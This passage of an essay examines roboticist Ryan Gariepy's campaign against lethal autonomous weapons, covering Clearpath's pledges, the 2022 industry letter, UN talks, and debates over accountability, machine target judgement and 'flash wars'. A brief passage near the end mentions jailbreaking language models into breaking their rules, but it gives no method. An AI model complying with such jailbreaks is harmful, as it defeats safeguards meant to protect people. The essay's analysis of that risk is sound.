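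Communitech doesn't report when Gariepy first saw the photographs, and nothing connects them with his decision to write the 2014 letter. It is also unclear whether a person controlled the guns. If someone did, the machines were not lethal autonomous weapons by his definition, and the 2014 pledge wouldn't have stopped Clearpath from building them itself.

A later letter covered that case. In October 2022 six robotics organisations promised not to arm their general-purpose robots, whether a human or a computer was in control. Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand* lists the six as Clearpath, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Unitree and Open Robotics. According to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), Clearpath helped write the letter as well as signing it. Gariepy was also on the board of Open Robotics, but his own part in the letter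 is unclear.

In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software for them, or help others do so. They also said they would review customers' plans for the robots "when possible" and look into technical features that could make misuse harder. Such a review might not have caught the university in Gariepy's story, because its own plans for the robot could have been harmless.

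The 2022 letter is narrower than Clearpath's earlier promises in other ways. The signatories said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, and they didn't ask for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the companies could still work with armies and police forces on other kinds of robots. The letter also doesn't define "advanced-mobility". Four of the six signatories are best known for robots that walk, so it is unclear whether the term covers Clearpath's four-wheeled Husky.

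### The pledge since the Rockwell sale

Rockwell bought Clearpath a year later. Neither company appears to have publicly restated or withdrawn the pledge since then. Hennessey's 2014 item was still on Clearpath's website in 2026, under Rockwell's branding. In July 2026, the newest post shown under Clearpath's "killer robots" tag was from August 2017.

That gap doesn't prove much, because the tag also lacks the 2018 pledge and the 2022 letter, both of which Clearpath signed while it was independent. A 2025 company description on a Robotics Council page lists the military among Clearpath's markets and leaves out the pledge, but so did the standard description at the end of the 2017 press release, even though that release was entirely about opposing these weapons. The more important change is that Rockwell now ultimately decides the policy, whereas in 2015 Gariepy could say it was his to change.

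Gariepy still doesn't have the law he wanted. On 21 November 2026, the CCW's member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but they did not commit to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating from an existing draft, but the CCW works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Canada opposes fully autonomous weapons, but before the conference it had avoided backing negotiations on a binding treaty, a position Martin calls "studied ambiguity" in *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*.

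## What is his case for a ban, and how well does it hold?

Gariepy has made five main arguments for a ban, starting with the 2014 letter and adding to them in talks and interviews. Some rest on what machines can't do yet, so they might justify waiting but not a permanent ban.

### Who decides to fire?

His central demand is that a human make the final decision to use lethal force, and his reason is mostly about blame. In *Disarmament in Times of War*, an FES interview from after the Rockwell sale, he accepts that machines already make life-and-death decisions in places with no civilians. He objects when a machine harms civilians and everyone can blame the code. In 2026 he told Scott that responsibility should stay with the military and not pass to "some engineer who wrote some code 10 years ago". That position would suit any engineer who sells robots to armies, but he has a point, because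 the officer who sends a weapon into a village should know more about who lives there than a programmer does.

One objection is that the law can already hold someone responsible. A machine has no *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires, but *Warfare* (2026) points out that a person still chose to use it and could answer for that choice. This objection works for a commander who deploys a weapon despite reports that it confuses farmers with soldiers. It is weaker if the weapon passed all its tests and then did something nobody expected, because the commander may have been neither malicious nor careless. So the argument about blame partly depends on how predictable the machines are.

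The rule also has to separate acceptable machines from unacceptable ones. A supply robot that chooses its own route to the front is easy to classify as acceptable, because it doesn't choose whom to shoot.

A scout is harder to judge. Suppose its software identifies a tank and sends the position to an artillery crew ten kilometres away. The crew decides whether to fire, so the scout passes. But the crew can't see the target, so if the "tank" is a tractor, they won't know to hold fire. If the army then connects the scout to a gun that fires automatically, the two become a lethal autonomous weapon, although nobody has changed the scout. Gariepy's answer in Geneva about the autonomous tank suggests that he would refuse to work on that scout if the customer told him about the gun.

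Phalanx is a defensive gun turret that protects warships from missiles. People switch it on and off but don't approve each shot, so the 2014 definition, read strictly, covers it whenever the target might have someone aboard. Gariepy told FES that humans are "in the loop" when they enable such a system and only "on the loop", watching, while it fires. He asks how large an area the weapon covers, how long it may operate and how much force it may use, but he doesn't ask navies to scrap it.

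Those are better questions than whether a human made the final decision, but they replace a clear rule with a set of limits that somebody has to negotiate. Defensive weapons need limits too. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that the Patriot air-defence system was involved in "a couple" of attacks on its own side in 2003.

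An operator who approves each strike in a few seconds meets the 2014 definition, because a human makes every final decision. Gariepy later took a stricter view, telling FES that control isn't meaningful unless it allows for people's reaction times and attention spans. His example was a safety driver who had to watch a self-driving car for hours and wasn't paying attention when it hit and killed someone crossing the road. He gives no minimum time for approving a strike, and there may not be a single right one, since three seconds could be enough to confirm an incoming missile but not to find out who is inside a house.

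### Can a machine judge a target?

The laws of war require attackers to tell combatants from civilians and forbid them to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. The 2014 letter says computers won't be able to make these "subjective decisions" in the foreseeable future.

If a sniper is in a block of flats, cameras and software may find the right window, but somebody must still decide whether stopping the sniper is worth the likely deaths of the neighbours. There is no common unit for measuring both. Gariepy told FES that an army can quickly teach an eighteen-year-old to use a weapon, but that this does not replace decades of experience of how and where to use one.

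Ronald Arkin, whose textbook Gariepy had named as an influence, thinks this expects too much of soldiers. An eighteen-year-old with a rifle doesn't have decades of experience either. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues that a robot doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the frightened, angry and exhausted people who fight wars now. A robot needn't protect itself, so it can hold fire when it isn't sure what it has found. It can combine information from many sensors quickly, and it needn't ignore evidence that contradicts what it expected. Arkin says this last failing is believed to have led the crew of the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. (The US Army partly funded his work.)

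The letter partly concedes this. It says a computer would "possibly" make fewer rash decisions under fire, but that a robot wouldn't have the morality or emotional understanding to resist an inhumane order. Both could be true, since a soldier's emotions can lead to a massacre or prevent one. Neither Gariepy nor Arkin has figures on which happens more often. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. That research is about reporting crimes rather than committing them, but it doesn't suggest that armies can rely on soldiers' consciences.

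Arkin's proposed solution is an "ethical governor", a program that checks an attack against the laws of war and the mission's orders. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that a robot with this program classifies the situation correctly. If its software mistakes a man's shovel for a rifle, the governor will judge the attack as if he were armed. Arkin doesn't claim to have solved this. He described the work as "baby-steps" and had tested a prototype only in simulation.

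He also wants much less than his opponents sometimes suggest. In *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a published debate, he argued against a ban but would limit the weapons to narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding the border between the two Koreas. They would work alongside soldiers, who could override them, and armies wouldn't use them against insurgents who live among civilians. He supports a moratorium until research shows whether the weapons can reduce civilian deaths.

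Neither man wanted armies to deploy these weapons at the time, but they disagreed about what should happen if the machines improved. "The foreseeable future" was a reasonable phrase in 2014, but an argument that machines can't do something fails once they can. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has an objection that would still apply. In *Robots and respect*, he grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics admit, but says it would still be unethical, for reasons that don't depend on the results. Gariepy can't easily adopt this objection, because he told FES that his own isn't really "about the machines per se". If machines learn to judge targets well, he will have to rely on his argument about blame.

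### Capable but unpredictable

In Geneva in 2015, Gariepy said that robot designers face a trade-off. A flexible machine can cope with situations its designers didn't foresee, but they can't predict everything it will do, and he worried that armies would choose flexibility. According to The New Atlantis, he took his examples from neural networks, programs that learn from many examples instead of following written rules. Networks that beat humans at sorting pictures could still mistake a uniform pattern for a familiar object, or fail to recognise a picture after a change too small for a person to notice.

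He later found a stranger example in his own company. OTTO was experimenting with a network that periodically identified other OTTO vehicles as household furniture. "It makes zero sense", he said in the Waterloo talk that Communitech reported. A person might confuse an OTTO with another factory vehicle, but is unlikely to mistake it for furniture. Such errors are a problem for anyone testing a weapon, because testers mostly check for mistakes they can imagine.

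In a factory, the separate safety system should keep such an error from hurting anybody. A weapon could also have a safe default, which is to hold fire. But an enemy who discovered how to cause these errors could then disable the weapon at will, and a ship whose turret holds fire may be lost. So a military would be tempted to let the weapon fire in uncertain cases.

The furniture story is only one anecdote from a research project, and Gariepy didn't say how often the error occurred. In April 2026 he told Scott that people used to deny that AI would make confusing mistakes, and that now everyone knows it does. He asked if an AI that can cite an article wrongly should decide whether to use lethal force.

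He is right that the errors haven't gone away, but that is a weaker claim than the one he made in Geneva. AI has become far more capable since 2015 while making fewer mistakes on many tasks, so capability and reliability can improve together. He needs to show that the remaining mistakes are hard to predict, but he has given examples and no measurements.

His best recent example is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a language model breaks its own rules. Unlike a machine with three buttons, a model that can respond to almost any sentence gives an attacker almost unlimited sentences to try. This does look like a drawback of flexibility, and Gariepy told FES that engineers still have to trade flexibility off against robustness and predictability.

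He also agreed with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. He suspected that Anthropic's staff knew things about the technology that outsiders didn't, but he was guessing, and a company may also refuse such work on moral grounds. The failings of language models are weak evidence about a program that only recognises incoming missiles. His argument is good against flexible, general-purpose systems but much weaker against a machine that does one narrow job.

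### The flash war

Gariepy argues that autonomous weapons could start a war by accident. In the Waterloo talk, he described such weapons facing each other across a disputed border. He said a single error, "one switch that gets flipped, one test case that hasn't been run", could lead to fighting that escalates before any human has time to intervene. He called this a "flash war", after the flash crashes that computer trading has caused on stock markets. The founders' letter he signed in 2017, which Clearpath Robotics (2017) quotes, also warned of conflict "at time scales faster than humans can comprehend".

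The best-known flash crash happened on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 9% in minutes. *Preventing a flash war* (2025), from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, explains that a large sale of futures contracts pushed prices down. Trading programs reacted by selling to one another at high speed, which lowered prices further and set off more selling. Each program was sensibly trying to avoid a loss for its owner, but together they wiped out about $1 trillion in value.

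The equivalent on Gariepy's border might begin with a sensor that mistakes a flock of birds for a drone. The gun fires, and a shell lands on the other side. The other army's system locates and destroys the gun. The first army's system treats this as an attack and hits back harder. As in the market, each response is reasonable by itself and triggers the next.

Gariepy himself pointed out that exchanges can cancel trades after a crash, but "you can't do that with human lives". Exchanges also have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. These work because one exchange controls the trading, while no one controls both armies in a war. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) makes the same point. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article proposes a treaty that would make weapons pause when a measure of escalation rises too quickly, but admits that an aggressor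 might learn to stay just below the threshold. These differences make a flash war harder to stop than a flash crash, which strengthens Gariepy's case.

Other differences between trading and war weaken the comparison. Trades take effect almost instantly, but tanks and even missiles take time to arrive, so commanders often have longer to react than traders do. The danger is greatest where the weapons are already within range of each other, as in Gariepy's example. Someone must also have given the machines permission to hit back across the border. A turret that can only shoot down incoming shells can't escalate a conflict very far, so limits on where autonomous weapons operate and how much force they use might prevent most of the danger without a ban on all of them.

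A ban might also fail to prevent a flash war. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), imagined one between the United States and China that ended in a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. Commanders with minutes to respond may simply accept the computer's recommendation. Human investors made the 2010 crash worse by selling too.

Still, a person can sometimes stop the process. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, as Scharre recounts on 80,000 Hours. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction. But he had time to telephone the radar stations, so Gariepy's insistence on meaningful control matters more here than his original definition.

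Nobody has yet seen a flash war. Countries have had automated air defences since at least the 1980s, but Scharre says they have seldom used the automatic modes in combat, so their record is only mildly reassuring. He also worries that if one army speeds up its decisions, its rivals will have to do the same even if the decisions get worse. Gariepy agrees that this pressure exists, but told FES that people can still decide how they want to conduct war.

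### Could people just not build them?

According to the letter, nobody needs killer robots to get self-driving cars, robot caregivers or safer factories. Gariepy accepts that military research has often helped civilians, and in Waterloo he mentioned nuclear power, satellite navigation and the internet. But he said a device that decides whether to kill somebody is "really only good for killing".

This seems right, and it means a ban would do little harm to civilian robotics. But it doesn't make the weapons any easier to prevent, because weapons developers can still use civilian technology. The same software can steer a robot round a crate or towards a person. In the debate, Arkin warned fellow researchers that someone will eventually put any valuable work into a military system, whoever paid for it.

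Gariepy replies that a technology doesn't have to spread just because it exists. People reached the moon in the 1960s, he told the Waterloo audience, so "Where is my moon cottage?" The comparison is poor because a moon cottage would be extremely expensive and not much use, whereas an autonomous weapon could be cheap and very useful to an army. Gariepy had said so himself in 2014, when a reporter asked how far off such weapons were: "We can do it right now, with parts I bought off the Internet", according to Robohub's *This military robotics company vows to never make a killer robot* (2014).

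This is why some people think a ban is hopeless. The technology writer Evan Ackerman argued that nobody can stop armed autonomous robots from existing, so engineers should make them ethical. Gizmodo quoted his argument in 2015 to disagree with it. Arkin noted that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139.

Chemical weapons would have been a better example than the moon. They are deadly and within the reach of many countries, yet most states have given them up, and an international organisation inspects for them. In the same talk, Gariepy compared the threat from autonomous weapons to the threat from chemical weapons, though he thought autonomous weapons might be harder to control. He was probably right, because inspectors can test for nerve gas, but a remotely controlled gun and an autonomous one can look identical and differ only in their software.

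A ban could still do some good without stopping everybody. It might not prevent a small group from building one weapon, but an army that wants 50,000 needs factories, budgets and training, which are harder to hide. Gariepy was talking about scale when he brought up the moon, and his argument is much more convincing if he means that governments can refuse to mass-produce these weapons. So far the governments that matter most haven't agreed to do that. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia watered down November's agreement.

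### Selling robots to armies

Gariepy did not contradict himself by campaigning against a kind of armed robot while Clearpath, the company he co-founded, sold robots to armed forces, though it can look hypocritical. He says he objects to one type of weapon, not to armies. "Even the United Nations was not designed to outlaw war", he said in Waterloo. A company could likewise sell trucks to an army while campaigning against land mines.

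He is less consistent about how robots affect war. He asked in the same talk whether the Vietnam War would have ended as quickly if American soldiers hadn't been dying every day. But remotely controlled robots also keep soldiers alive, and he told Morley that keeping service members "out of harm's way" was one of the benefits of unmanned systems. If fewer casualties make wars last longer, some of the robots he was happy to sell would have that effect.

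His practical defence is that buyers who want autonomous weapons stay away from Clearpath. This defence doesn't cover anyone who gets a robot second-hand or on loan, like the company he believed had borrowed the armed one.

That supports the law he wanted, since a law could also bind the borrower. Peter Asaro, a campaigner against these weapons, has argued that a ban would let companies like Clearpath innovate without worrying about misuse of their products, according to Stanford CIS's *We Can Now Build Autonomous Killing Machines*. A ban would at least reduce that worry. In 2014, a writer for Vice argued more bluntly that Clearpath's pledge would change little unless giants such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman joined. Gariepy could agree with this too, because he was asking for a treaty as well as better behavior from companies.

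By 2026 he spoke more enthusiastically about defence. He told Scott that Canada, with its small population and huge Arctic territory, was "the perfect place for robotics", and that its military needed robots as "force multipliers", which let a small force do the work of a larger one. He wanted the country to learn from Ukraine and modernise to prepare for future wars rather than past ones. He has also told the University of Waterloo that developers should think about how to contribute to "the security of our nation". As chair of the Canadian Robotics Council, he represents an industry that could gain from military spending on robots.

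Much of this fits the 2014 letter, which already accepted military clients, but his stated support for armed robots is new. He told Scott he supports "even weaponized robots, to some degree", with reasonable controls and certification. The 2014 definition left room for armed robots under human control, but the letter didn't endorse them. Others in Canadian robotics are more careful about this. Brent Barron of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research told The Logic that most of the country's dual-use work was "not just putting a gun on a robot".

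Gariepy has also changed what he emphasises. When Scott asked where to draw the line on lethal force, he talked about accountability, testing and certification, and did not repeat his call for a ban. Scott edited the interview for length, so the omission may mean little. In the FES interview, which carries a note that his views aren't Rockwell's official position, he described treaties as only one way to control these weapons, alongside national regulation, norms and discussions within industry. He wondered whether people living safely in North America could tell other countries not to develop technology to defend themselves. He still thought it would be wrong for Ukraine to let drones kill autonomously on its own soil, where its civilians live.
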